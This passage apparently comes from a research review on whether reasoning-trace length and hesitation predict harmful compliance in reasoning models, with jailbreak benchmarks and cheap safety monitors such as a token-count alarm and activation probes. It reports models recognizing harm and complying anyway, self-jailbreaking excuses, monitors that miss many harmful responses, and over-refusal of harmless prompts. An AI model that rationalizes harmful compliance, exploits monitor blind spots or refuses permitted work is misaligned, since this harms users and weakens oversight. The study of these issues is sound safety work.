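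Trace length is informative in other settings. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* reports that it predicts whether an answer is correct about as well as the model's stated confidence does. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for problem difficulty, and they link it to points in the trace where the model is unsure which word should come next. With a harmful request, the same kind of uncertainty could lengthen the trace whether the model refuses or complies. Length would then identify requests that the model finds hard to judge without indicating how it will respond.

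## Prompt difficulty, model differences and other causes of long reasoning

Prompt difficulty could confound the link between reasoning length and harmful compliance. A harder request takes more reasoning, and a model may also be worse at recognizing and refusing it. Harmful compliance would then follow longer traces on average, even if trace length did not affect the model's decision.

### Longer traces on harder prompts

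*RAPO* has the clearest figures on this. It tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on StrataSword, a collection of harmful requests at three levels of complexity. Level one requests are explicit, level two requests use role play, a hypothetical or a research excuse, and level three requests involve ciphers, code, logical traps or several steps. It also tested the model on SORRY-Bench prompts with and without jailbreaks. "Safety share" in the table is the percentage of the trace that concerns safety.

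| Prompts | Thinking tokens | Attack success | Safety share, harmful compliance | Safety share, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrataSword, level 1 | 371 | 9% | 27.2% | 55.1% |
| StrataSword, level 2 | 712 | 36% | 18.7% | 41.9% |
| StrataSword, level 3 | 1,096 | 58% | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| SORRY-Bench, plain | 596 | 34% | 17.6% | 36.8% |
| SORRY-Bench, jailbreaks | 743 | 50% | 15.7% | 27.9% |

Traces were about three times as long at the most complex StrataSword level as at the simplest, and attack success rose from 9 to 58 percent. Adding jailbreaks to SORRY-Bench had a similar but smaller effect. The token counts combine refusals with compliance, so they can't show whether the longer traces within a level were the ones that ended in compliance.

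### How pooling can create a signal

As an invented example with similar numbers, suppose a model answers 100 harmful prompts at each level, and all its traces at a given level are the same length.

| Level | Thinking tokens | Harmful compliance | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 700 | 35 | 65 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 60 | 40 |

Within each difficulty level, length does not predict the outcome, so the AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the levels gives an AUROC of 0.74, with traces averaging 900 tokens before compliance and 644 before refusal. This is higher than the roughly 0.60 implied by Failure-First's original averages. Real traces vary in length within each level, which would weaken the effect, but a mix of easy and hard prompts could still produce a gap like the one Failure-First first reported.

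Pooling prompts of different difficulty can even reverse the apparent relationship between reasoning length and compliance. Suppose the model in the example produces 50 more reasoning tokens whenever it refuses. At every difficulty level, all the refusals then follow longer traces than all the compliant answers, yet the pooled AUROC is still 0.61. Given two equally difficult prompts, one refused and one complied with, an alarm based on the pooled figures would always rate the refusal as more likely to be compliance.

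Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) found a milder version in a comparison of languages. The correlation between a model's confidence and its faithfulness, meaning how far its answer depends on its written reasoning, was −0.97 across language averages but −0.01 within each language.

Differences in difficulty can also hide a real relation. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed data on people solving visual puzzles. On a given puzzle, successful attempts took longer than failed ones. But people also solved easy puzzles faster and more often, so the two patterns nearly cancelled out when all the puzzles were pooled. The same could have happened in Failure-First's reanalysis, where the AUROC of 0.503 came from a mixture of prompts and models.

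### What the extra tokens are for

The safety shares in the table are the figures behind *RAPO*'s finding that refusals devote more of the trace to safety than compliant answers do. They imply that reasoning not about safety took up at most about 270 tokens per trace at level one and at least about 820 at level three, so most of the extra length came from working on the task.

The safety share is a crude measure. A sentence counts as safety reasoning if it contains any string from a list that includes "harm", "risk", "avoid" and "cannot". A sentence about how to avoid detection would count, as would one that mentions a pharmacy, because "pharmacy" contains "harm". A model that has decided to refuse will also write sentences like "I cannot help with this" and do little work on the task. The higher share before refusals may therefore partly result from the decision to refuse.

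The paper also offers a theorem, which holds that the amount of safety reasoning needed for a refusal grows in proportion to the complexity of the prompt. It treats a prompt as the average of one harmful idea and *k* harmless ones. The harmful idea alone gives a safety score of δ, between 0 and 1, and the harmless ideas score zero, so the whole prompt scores only δ/(*k* + 1). The model refuses when the score reaches δ. Each step of safety reasoning raises the score by η(1 − δ)/(*k* + 1), where η is the strength of a step's effect. The number of steps *t* needed for a refusal is therefore

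*t* ≥ *k*δ / (η(1 − δ)).

If δ and η are both 0.5, a prompt with one harmless idea needs two steps of safety reasoning, and a prompt with three harmless ideas needs six.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the ideas in a prompt have nothing in common, that a simplified attention layer updates the safety score as if by one step of training, and that every safety step correctly identifies the harmful idea. It also assumes that the rest of the trace has no effect, which rules out the self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach observed. The main conclusion follows almost directly from treating the prompt as an average of its ideas, because each added harmless idea dilutes the harmful one.

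Even if the theorem holds for real models, it concerns safety reasoning, not the total length of the trace. A longer trace on an equally complex prompt could be safer if the extra text is about safety, or more dangerous if it is about how to carry out the request.

*RAPO* then trained models to match their safety reasoning to the complexity of the prompt. For Qwen3-1.7B, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 70.9 to 15.8 percent. However, the training also rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Attack success was 22.3 percent with only this reward and 34.4 percent with only the reward for suitable safety reasoning, which is barely below the 36.1 percent reached after an initial round of training on examples. Rewarding suitable safety reasoning seems to have helped mainly when combined with the reward for correct refusals and answers.

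### Harmful requests in scattered pieces

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of difficulty in *Is Reasoning Capability Enough for Safety in Long-Context Language Models?* They split harmful requests into incomplete pieces, scattered the pieces through a long document and asked models a neutral question that required combining them. The harmful purpose became clear only once a model had combined the pieces.

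When the document contained the whole request, the models responded safely about 95 percent of the time, even in documents of 64,000 tokens. When they had to assemble the request from pieces, the average rate of safe responses fell to between 40 and 45 percent, depending on how the pieces fitted together. The researchers counted an answer as unsafe only if it fully served the harmful purpose, so these figures overstate how safe the models were.

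For GPT-OSS-120B, the position of the pieces in the document made little difference. Fu and colleagues conclude that models could find and combine the pieces but often failed to recognize the result as harmful. Combining them presumably takes extra reasoning, so this would be another case where difficulty both lengthens the trace and makes compliance more likely. The effect on length is an inference, because the study measured trace length at different effort settings, not different levels of difficulty.

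The effort settings show the opposite relation between length and safety. The table gives averages for GPT-OSS-120B on the scattered requests.

| Effort setting | Thinking tokens | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 27.0% |
| Medium | 220 | 64.6% |
| High | 599 | 80.4% |

Pooling equal numbers of responses from the three settings, with every trace at the average length for its setting, would give an AUROC of about 0.26. Short traces would then be the warning sign, and almost exactly as strong as long traces were in the invented example. Long reasoning can therefore appear to signal either danger or safety, depending on whether a collection varies more in prompt difficulty or in its models' effort settings.

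### Length as a sign of a wrong answer

Many more researchers have studied whether length predicts mistakes on ordinary questions. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* reports an average AUROC of 0.73 across ten sets of questions for one 32-billion-parameter model. A higher AUROC means that longer traces more often end in wrong answers. Correct traces also got longer as questions got harder, but difficulty doesn't explain the whole signal. The signal weakened on the hardest questions, and all the models in the study were derived from Qwen.

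*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that the strength of reasoning length as a signal depends heavily on the type of question. Across eight models, length had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. Length also transferred least well of the signals in the study. In all eight models, its AUROC was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on four other sets of questions than on the main mathematics set.

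Studies that sample the same question repeatedly can rule out differences between questions. *ShorterBetter* (2025) collected ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. On the same problem, wrong answers were on average more than 5,000 tokens longer than right ones in both DeepSeek models it tested. *Re²* (2026) took 128 samples per problem and also found that shorter traces were usually more accurate. It attributes many long traces to early mistakes that the model rarely recovers from.

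Longer reasoning does not always go with worse performance. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found that most models did slightly better when their traces were longer, although the correlation was statistically significant for only two of them. Thoroughness may help more with the paper's task, extracting causes and effects from documents, than with a mathematics problem.

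These results show that length can carry information about mistakes beyond the difficulty of the question. But harmful compliance isn't the same as a mistake, because a model can carry out a harmful request competently or badly. If the findings from mathematics apply to harmful tasks, the longest traces before compliance may be the most likely to end in faulty instructions. Length would then be a sign of less dangerous help. A judge that rates only willingness to comply would not distinguish faulty instructions from working ones.

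### Other confounds

Several other factors can affect both trace length and the recorded outcome. Most of them can push the apparent relation in either direction.

| Factor | Makes long traces look more dangerous if | Makes long traces look safer if |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | wordier models comply more often | wordier models refuse more often |
| Language | languages that need more tokens have weaker safety training | models are more cautious in those languages |
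| Topic | models are more lenient on technical topics that need long reasoning | models are stricter on those topics |
| Token limits | a study drops unfinished traces that were heading for refusal | a study counts unfinished traces as safe |
| Judge errors | the judge wrongly flags long, careful answers | the judge misses harmful details in long answers |

Differences between model families are probably the hardest to ignore. In the study of causes and effects, the median trace was about 3,000 tokens for a small Llama model that wasn't trained to reason, and 15,000 to 29,000 for the reasoning models. Dividing each trace's length by the model's average would remove this difference in scale, but it wouldn't help if long traces mean different things in different models. *SELFDOUBT* describes length as an inconsistent sign of uncertainty across models, and Failure-First found similar variation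 in response length.

*SEER* (2025), a study of shortening traces, notes that very long reasoning can hit the token limit and fail for that reason, which makes length look like a better predictor of mistakes. As noted earlier, unfinished responses may instead count as safe in a safety study, which would make length look like a weaker predictor of unsafe compliance.

A token limit can also cut off responses to some prompts more often than others. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested how different opening words changed a model's refusals. Fewer than 6 percent of responses to unsafe prompts reached the token limit, but with one of the openings, 19 percent of responses to safe prompts did. Comparing trace lengths under such a limit would understate how long the traces for safe prompts naturally run.

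Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that how well response length appears to predict errors depends on how answers are graded. When they graded answers to factual questions by overlap with a reference answer, length seemed to predict errors about as well as more sophisticated methods. When a language model did the grading, length ranked last. Overlap grading favored short answers, and the resulting grading mistakes made length look useful.

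Language models were the graders least biased by length in that study, which is reassuring for safety research that uses them as judges. But the answers in the study were short and had a single correct solution, whereas a judge of harmful compliance may have to assess several pages. The problem is worse if the judge also reads the trace, as it did in *RAPO*'s main tests, because a longer trace contains more text it could flag.

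### Why forced length doesn't answer the question

Forcing a trace to be longer or shorter tests whether length affects the outcome, but a length-based monitor works only if a trace's natural length predicts the outcome. In research on correctness, these two relationships can run in opposite directions. Hu and colleagues report that accuracy rises at first as models reason for longer, then peaks and declines. Yet wrong answers often have longer traces than right ones, so the initial gains from extra reasoning don't show that a long trace is a sign of a reliable answer.

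A trace cut off at 500 tokens also differs from one that ends naturally at 500, since the model may still have been reasoning about the request. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) note in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* that when a prompt or setting shortens the reasoning, the model may have stopped sooner without reaching its answer sooner. They therefore compare paired runs of the same question at matched points in the reasoning.

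For these reasons, the large drop in harmful compliance when researchers removed the DeepSeek models' traces can't justify treating long traces as a warning sign, and the safety gains from higher effort in Fu and colleagues' study can't justify treating short ones that way. A fifth of the high-effort responses in that study were unsafe, but they could have followed the longest traces, the shortest or neither.

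### Comparing repeated answers to the same prompt

The best test would be to sample many responses to each prompt from a single model at a fixed effort setting, then compare the traces that led to refusal with those that led to harmful compliance. The prompt, topic, language and model would be the same for both groups, so none of them could explain a difference in length.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) used this design to study correctness in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* They generated 16 traces per question from each of ten models and discarded questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. For each trace, they subtracted the question's average length from the trace's length and the question's average accuracy from its score, then correlated the two differences. A 1,200-token trace would count as long on a question where the average was 900 tokens and short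 on one where it was 1,500.

In most of the models, shorter traces were still more accurate after this adjustment, especially on harder mathematics questions. Feng and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for each model because the way they reason differs so much. Wang's data had only one attempt per model on each problem, so comparisons on the same problem were between different models and couldn't separate a model's usual way of reasoning from its success on a particular run.

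A safety version would need a token limit high enough that almost every trace can finish. The judge should see only the final response, and people should check a sample of its labels for errors related to length. Safe completions should have their own category.

Such a study wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose a model gives 32 responses to a prompt, 8 harmful and 24 refusals. The standard error of the AUROC for that prompt alone is about 0.12, too large to be useful. Averaging the AUROC over 100 such prompts reduces the standard error to about 0.012, small enough to reliably distinguish a true value of 0.55 from chance. The main difficulty is finding prompts with mixed outcomes, because for many requests a model almost always refuses or almost always answers.

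If the average AUROC within prompts were clearly above 0.5, length would help predict the model's decision even when the prompt is the same. A value below 0.5 would support the view that longer deliberation is safer. A value near 0.5, with a higher AUROC for the pooled data, would mean that length mainly identifies difficult prompts. Length might then still help find harmful compliance, but only while most of the difficult requests a model receives are harmful.

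No published study appears to have made this comparison for refusals and harmful compliance. Yamaguchi and colleagues have already done much of the necessary sampling, as have Ri and colleagues, by running each prompt several times. Counting the thinking tokens in those traces for each prompt would take much less work than generating them did.

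## What hesitation and changes of stance in the text reveal

Of two 500-token reasoning traces, one may be mostly about how to carry out a request and the other about whether to help at all. If back-and-forth about whether to help is more common before compliance than before refusal, or the reverse, the text contains a signal that a token count misses.

Researchers have measured hesitation in three main ways. A stance change is a point in the reasoning trace where the model switches between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Weighing both sides means treating the decision as open and considering reasons to help and to refuse. Explicit recognition of harm means calling the request harmful, illegal or against policy. A model can call a request harmful in the first sentence of its trace and refuse in the second, without changing stance or weighing both sides. *HarmThoughts*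 (2026), a benchmark for detecting harmful behavior in traces, makes finer distinctions between flagging a danger, reasoning about moral principles and looking up a specific rule.

### Traces that weigh both sides

The broadest evidence comes from *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026), an anonymous draft submitted to COLM 2026 that appears to be unpublished. The researchers tested 18 models in three runs, each with 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 harmless but sensitive ones from OR-Bench. GPT-4o-mini sorted 2,844 reasoning traces into three categories. Deliberative traces treat whether to comply or refuse as an open question. Assessment traces evaluate the request, and may mention risks or guidelines, but treat the choice as easy. Minimal traces contain little or no reasoning about safety.

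| Category | Share of traces | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative | 61% | 81% | 81% | 0.62 |
| Assessment | 18% | 61% | 97% | 0.58 |
| Minimal | 21% | 59% | 89% | 0.48 |

The draft treats assessment traces as a red flag because their near-perfect record on harmless prompts makes it easy to overlook that models complied with 39 percent of the harmful ones. The last column gives Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. J is only slightly higher for deliberative traces than for assessment traces, because models that deliberated refused more prompts of both kinds. They refused 19 percent of the harmless prompts, compared with 3 percent after an assessment trace.

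In this study, models refused harmful prompts more often when their reasoning showed hesitation. They complied with harmful prompts after 19 percent of deliberative traces and 39 percent of assessment traces. Harmful prompts accounted for 18 percent of the compliant answers that followed deliberation and 28 percent of those that followed assessment. An alarm triggered by hesitation would therefore have flagged the traces that were less likely to lead to unsafe compliance.

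### How far to trust the categories

Three language models labelled a sample of 150 traces to check the categories. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (the equivalent of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of 0.48. The draft also reports that at least two of the three agreed on 98 percent of the traces, but random labels in the same proportions would produce a majority about 86 percent of the time.

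Most of the disagreement was over whether to label a trace as deliberation or assessment. Of the 92 traces that GPT-4o-mini had labeled as deliberation, 18 were assessment by majority vote. When the researchers simulated errors at this rate, the figures for assessment traces moved from 61 to roughly 69 percent and from 97 to roughly 90 percent, so the pattern weakened but remained.

Circularity is a more serious worry. GPT-4o-mini saw only the trace, not the final response, but the trace often reveals what the response will be. A trace that ends in a decision to decline usually mentions what could go wrong, which makes it more likely to be labeled deliberative. The label may therefore partly record the decision it is supposed to predict. The researchers reply that deliberative traces contain arguments on both sides, but they acknowledge that hiding the decision language from the classifier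 would be a stronger check.

The draft also tries to rule out prompt difficulty, using 297 prompts that had produced a deliberative trace in one model and an assessment trace in another. The gap remained. On the harmful prompts, models refused 83 percent of the time with deliberative traces and 59 percent with assessment traces. The draft concludes that the style of reasoning explains the difference. But this comparison holds only the prompt constant, and a model that tends both to deliberate and to refuse would produce the same result. Qwen3 235B Thinking, for instance, wrote deliberative traces 85 percent of the time and refused 46 percent of the harmless prompts. According to the draft, the pattern also holds within individual models, but it gives no figures. Each model answered with its randomness setting at zero, so the study can't compare a hesitant trace with a confident one from the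 same model on the same prompt.

### Reasoning and calibration in five families

The researchers also compared five reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same families. They measured calibration with Youden's J, so a model scores well only if it both refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones.

| Reasoning / non-reasoning model | Reasoning | Non-reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
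| DeepSeek R1 / V3 | 0.71 | 0.54 | +0.17 |
| QwQ 32B / Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.74 | 0.72 | +0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash / 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.65 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking / Instruct | 0.43 | 0.65 | −0.22 |
| o4-mini / GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.47 | 0.83 | −0.36 |

The study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.14 or more. By that standard, reasoning improved calibration in one of the five model families, worsened it in two and had an unclear effect in the other two. OpenAI's o4-mini shows why over-refusal matters. It refused 96 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 90 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini, but it also refused 49 percent of harmless prompts, while GPT-4.1 Mini refused 7 percent.

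These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because most of the pairs differ in age, size or training. According to the draft, the strongest comparison is between the two Qwen3 models, which share a base model. The harmless prompts were also designed to provoke refusals. o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini both had perfect scores on a small set whose 25 harmless prompts came from real ChatGPT conversations.

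Deliberative text did not guarantee a good decision. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Thinking both deliberated often, but of 104 prompts where both deliberated, R1 alone was right on 28 and Qwen3 Thinking alone was right on 8. The errors that Qwen3 Thinking made and Qwen3 Instruct avoided were no more common after deliberation than without it. The draft emphasizes that 79 percent of these errors followed deliberative traces, but 85 percent of all Qwen3 Thinking's traces were deliberative.

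R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained to imitate R1's traces, wrote longer traces than R1 (an average of 4,729 characters, compared with 3,533) but refused fewer harmful prompts (65 percent, compared with 85 percent). Both models refused 8 percent of harmless prompts, so R1 wasn't simply more cautious. The researchers credit R1's reinforcement learning, which included a reward for harmless responses, but R1 is also about twenty times larger, which could explain some of the gap. A model can therefore learn to reason at length without learning to refuse harmful prompts as often as the model it imitates. These averages don't show whether either model's longer traces were less safe than its shorter ones.

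The researchers then told seven reasoning models to answer directly. Only o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped producing traces. Calibration fell from 0.45 to 0.22 in o4-mini and hardly changed in Gemini. The draft presents o4-mini's drop as a sign that its reasoning contributed to its decisions. But calibration also fell by 0.22 in R1, 0.28 in GPT-5 Mini and 0.31 in GPT-5 Nano, which all kept producing traces, so the instruction itself may have caused the drop in o4-mini.

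### Does a change of stance change the outcome?

Ri and colleagues tested the effect of hesitation directly. They generated four traces from each of their four models for each of 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, then split the traces into sentences. Three language models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, neutral or leaning towards compliance, and the researchers used the majority label. Agreement between the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64, somewhat higher than in the 18-model study, although the tasks differ.

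For each stance change, the researchers cut the trace in two places: after the last sentence with the old stance and after the last sentence with the new one. They generated 100 final responses from each cut and compared the refusal rates. The effect of the change is

Δ = *s*(*q*_after − *q*_before),

where *q* is the share of responses that refuse, and *s* is +1 for a turn towards refusal and −1 for a turn towards compliance. Suppose 40 of the 100 responses refuse before a turn towards refusal, and 70 refuse after it. Δ is then +0.30, and the positive sign means that the outcome moved in the direction of the text. A negative value would mean that it moved the opposite way.

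Only 15 to 34 percent of traces, depending on the model, contained any stance change. Between 71 and 92 percent of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. About three quarters of them came when the outcome was already locked, meaning the refusal rate before the change was at most 5 percent or at least 95 percent.

| Model | Stance changes per trace | With a significant effect | Share with an effect |
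|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

At most about a third of traces contained a change of stance, so the Qwen3-8B and Olmo traces that did must have averaged more than three changes each. These traces swing back and forth, mostly with no measurable result. GPT-OSS-20B changed stance least often, but its changes were the most likely to matter. A count of stance changes would therefore mean different things in different models, as a token count does. Longer traces also have more room for changes, so a raw count could partly measure length.

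The test is likely to miss some effects. When the refusal rate is near 50 percent, a shift of less than about 14 percentage points would not reach significance with 100 responses on each side. A locked outcome can't move further in its own direction, so a turn towards compliance must score close to zero in a trace that already leads to compliance every time. The models also had to answer immediately after each cut, and the mathematics experiments by Zhou and colleagues showed that an immediate answer can differ from the one a model reaches if it continues reasoning.

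Hesitation in these models still does not look decisive. Even without the locked cases, most traces contain no stance change whose effect this test could have missed. But the stance changes that did have a significant effect moved the outcome in the direction of the text 87 to 98 percent of the time. Real deliberation seems to be uncommon in these models, though not absent.

### Recognizing harm and complying anyway

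A model that explicitly recognizes harm in its reasoning does not always refuse. Failure-First counted how often this happens by searching 2,554 traces for words such as "dangerous", "illegal" and "must refuse". The project has two versions of this count, which label the outcomes differently and give different rates. The table leaves out results with no clear outcome, and the last three rows are partly calculated from the published counts.

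| Measure | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant traces that recognize harm | 26.0% (422 of 1,620) | 34.2% (274 of 801) |
| Refusals that recognize harm | 71.8% (318 of 443) | 61.0% (350 of 574) |
| Compliance rate after recognizing harm | 57.0% | 43.9% |
| Compliance rate without recognizing harm | 90.6% | 70.2% |

Failure-First stresses the first row, which shows that models often comply after noting the danger. The other rows matter as much for a warning signal, because they show that recognizing harm, though an unreliable sign of safety, isn't a sign of danger. In both versions, recognition was far more common before refusals than before compliance, and traces in which the model recognized harm were much less likely to end in compliance than other traces.

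The two versions reach opposite conclusions about reasoning models because they emphasize different rates. In the first, 19 percent of reasoning models' compliant traces recognized harm, compared with 29 percent for other models, and Failure-First suggested that reasoning helps models act on their concerns. In the second, reasoning models complied in 70 percent of the traces where they recognized harm, compared with 39 percent for other models, and the project concluded that reasoning gives models more opportunity to argue themselves into complying. Both patterns appear in both versions. The second rate is the better measure of whether models act on the harm they recognize, because the first is also low for models that rarely recognize harm. This favors the second conclusion, though most of the reasoning-model traces came from very small models.

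Keyword matching inflates these counts. A trace that calls a request "not harmful" is scored as recognizing harm. Some of the published examples of compliance are plainly refusals. In one, a model is told to skip a count of surgical instruments and replies that it can't comply. Failure-First also found a turn marked by "but" or "however" in 88 percent of the traces that recognized harm before compliance. It reports no comparable figure for refusals, and such common words probably appear in many of those too.

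Studies with better labelling confirm the pattern. Yong and Bach's self-jailbreaking models recognized harm before making most of their excuses. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, used a language model rather than keywords to judge recognition. The models they tested recognized the risk in 94.2 percent of harmful requests, but 52.3 percent of their responses were unsafe. Recognition this common can't distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones. Depending on how many of the other 5.8 percent of responses were unsafe, the unsafe share when the models recognized the risk was between 49 and 56 percent, close to the overall rate.

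Mao and colleagues also classified how five models justified unsafe answers to jailbreaks. In about half of the cases, the justification was that a warning would make the answer acceptable. In most of the others, the models reinterpreted the request as innocent. The models failed to notice the harm at all in only 1 to 9 percent of cases.

Models differ widely in how often they recognize a request as harmful before giving a harmful answer. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studied the effects of using reinforcement learning to reward misbehavior in models that developers had trained to have a particular character. These models called the request harmful, or questioned whether to answer it, before about 86 percent of their seriously harmful answers. GPT-OSS-20B did so before 24 percent of its seriously harmful answers.

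Agents that operate a computer also show a gap between recognizing harm and stopping. In *SEAM* (2026), researchers showed agents the pages from a task and asked for a judgment. With thinking on, the agents chose to stop on 90 to 97 percent of harmful tasks and 9 to 15 percent of matched harmless ones. With thinking off, those figures were 62 to 73 percent and 38 to 44 percent. Thinking made the agents much better at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones, but when they carried out the tasks, they often noted the harm in their reasoning and went ahead.

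A small experiment in *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) suggests that recognizing an unsafe request and refusing it are separate steps. As a medical model read requests, signs of concern appeared for 11 of the 14 unsafe ones it later refused, all six unsafe ones it answered, and none of the 20 harmless ones. Signs of an intention to refuse mostly appeared only after the model began to write, and they never appeared for the six unsafe requests it answered.

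### Signs of a decision and causes of one

In the 18-model study, models refuse harmful prompts more often after deliberative traces, but the study doesn't test whether the deliberation causes the refusals. The stance-change experiment by Ri and colleagues does test cause and effect, and in it most sentences that look like deliberation have no effect. Both results could hold if a cautious model, or a prompt that looks suspicious, produces both the hesitant text and the refusal. The success of probes on the first token fits this explanation, because something that predicts the outcome is present before the model has written any hesitant text.

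The sentence in a trace that decides the outcome can also show no hesitation. In the experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues, the outcome usually depended on whether the opening treated the task as the model's own or as someone else's request. An opening that called a question about identity theft "really concerning" led to an average compliance score of 0.07, no lower than one that expressed no concern. A monitor looking for expressions of concern would have missed how the opening framed the task.

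The text is still relevant. When Yong and Bach replaced a single excuse with a neutral sentence, the change in the model's internal scores almost disappeared. They chose sentences that contained an excuse, while Ri and colleagues tested every change of stance. Both results can be right if only a few sentences matter a great deal.

A warning signal only needs to predict the outcome, not cause it. On the present evidence, hesitation alone predicts refusal more often than harmful compliance, which counts against treating it as a sign of danger. Recognition of the danger combined with length may be more useful. Failure-First found a large gap in thinking tokens among traces with words of concern. This suggests that a trace in which the model notes the danger and then continues for a long time may deserve more suspicion than one that is merely long, though harder prompts could also explain the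 gap.

Ri and colleagues' data could provide a better test because they include four traces from the same model for every prompt. Ri and colleagues measured how each stance change affected the outcome, but did not report whether traces with stance changes end in compliance more often than other traces for the same prompt.

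## Whether a length alarm would work as a cheap monitor

Checking a trace for hesitation requires the full text and a language model to read it. Counting tokens requires neither, so a company that serves millions of responses a day might accept a weak signal if it saved enough money. *VerbosityGuard* proposes a monitor that counts the tokens in each final response and flags any with 661 or more. Flagged responses go through a keyword filter and then a language model, which takes about a second and costs up to one cent per check. The monitor checks only occasional samples of shorter responses.

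The 661-token threshold applies to response tokens; thinking tokens did no better than chance in the same data. A long reasoning trace could in principle trigger a warning before the user sees any of the answer, but 661 response tokens is roughly 500 words. By then, a model that displays its answer as it writes has shown the user about a page of instructions.

With a threshold of 661 tokens, the alarm caught 63 percent of the harmful responses and falsely flagged 37 percent of the refusals. Failure-First chose this threshold because it had the highest Youden's J on the same responses, so the alarm would probably do somewhat worse on new data.

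### One harmful response in a thousand

Harmful responses made up 46 percent of the test data, which is why 59 percent of the flagged responses were harmful. *VerbosityGuard* warns that this share, the alarm's precision, would be much lower in real traffic, but it doesn't estimate how low.

Suppose a service produces a million responses and 1,000 of them are harmful. The alarm flags 629 of these, along with 37.3 percent of the 999,000 harmless responses, or about 373,000. Its precision is about 0.17 percent, with nearly 600 false alarms for every correct one. The table repeats the calculation for the other thresholds in the proposal.

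| Threshold (response tokens) | Harmful responses caught | False alarm rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 harmful in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 76% | 51% | 55% | 0.15% |
| 661 | 63% | 37% | 59% | 0.17% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 24% | 62% | 0.20% |
| 1,500 | 33% | 14% | 66% | 0.24% |

The alarm's bigger problem is the 371 harmful responses it misses, because the stronger classifier never sees them. False alarms matter less in this design because they only trigger another check, though low precision would rule out an alarm that blocked responses by itself. Security teams face a similar choice when software discards alerts before an analyst reads them. According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), such filters typically have to miss fewer than 2 percent of real threats. With a threshold of 661 tokens,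 the length alarm misses 37 percent of harmful responses. With a threshold of 400, it still misses 24 percent and flags half of all traffic.

The savings are also modest. At one cent per check, classifying all one million responses would cost $10,000, and classifying only the flagged ones would cost about $3,700. The company would save about $17 for every harmful response it let through unchecked.

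### Refusals are the wrong comparison

Even these figures may be too favorable, because they apply a false alarm rate measured on refusals to every safe response. Most safe responses in ordinary traffic are helpful answers to harmless requests, such as a travel plan or a working program, rather than refusals, and many are long.

If models write more when they comply than when they refuse, as *VerbosityGuard* suggests, they should write just as much when they comply with harmless requests. In *ThinkSafe*, responses to harmless prompts were even longer than responses to harmful ones.

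Suppose the million responses consist of 1,000 harmful answers, 9,000 refusals and 990,000 helpful answers, and that helpful answers exceed 661 tokens as often as harmful ones do. The alarm then raises about 626,000 false alarms, and its precision falls to 0.10 percent. Harmful responses make up the same share of all traffic, so the company could do equally well by checking responses at random.

The alarm would work better for a service whose ordinary answers are mostly short. It beats random checks whenever harmful answers exceed the threshold more often than ordinary answers do. Failure-First's test can't show whether they do, because all its prompts are adversarial.

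More sophisticated monitors can fail in the same way. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes that read a model's activations, using thresholds set on other data. The main probes had a low false alarm rate on one benchmark, but they blocked most of the harmless requests matched by topic to harmful ones.

### Reading activations instead of counting tokens

Anyone who runs a model can also examine its activations. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach compared a linear probe on these activations with monitors that read the trace's text. They had S1.1-7B write traces of about 500 tokens in response to harmful requests, cut each trace off after every sentence, and generated a final response from each shortened trace. The probe and the text monitors then predicted whether that response would be safe.

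The probe used the activations at the end of the last sentence before the cut. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. Here they measure how well each monitor identified the *safe* responses, which were the minority.

| Monitor | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, reading the trace | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
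| The benchmark's harm classifier, reading the trace | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| ModernBERT, trained on the traces | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| Guessing | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |

The probe beat every text-based monitor on all three benchmarks. Its lead was smaller on two DeepSeek models, where its F1 scores on StrongREJECT were 56 and 58, compared with 44 and 52 for the best text monitors. On a measure that covers all possible thresholds, one text classifier matched the probe on one of these models and beat it on the other.

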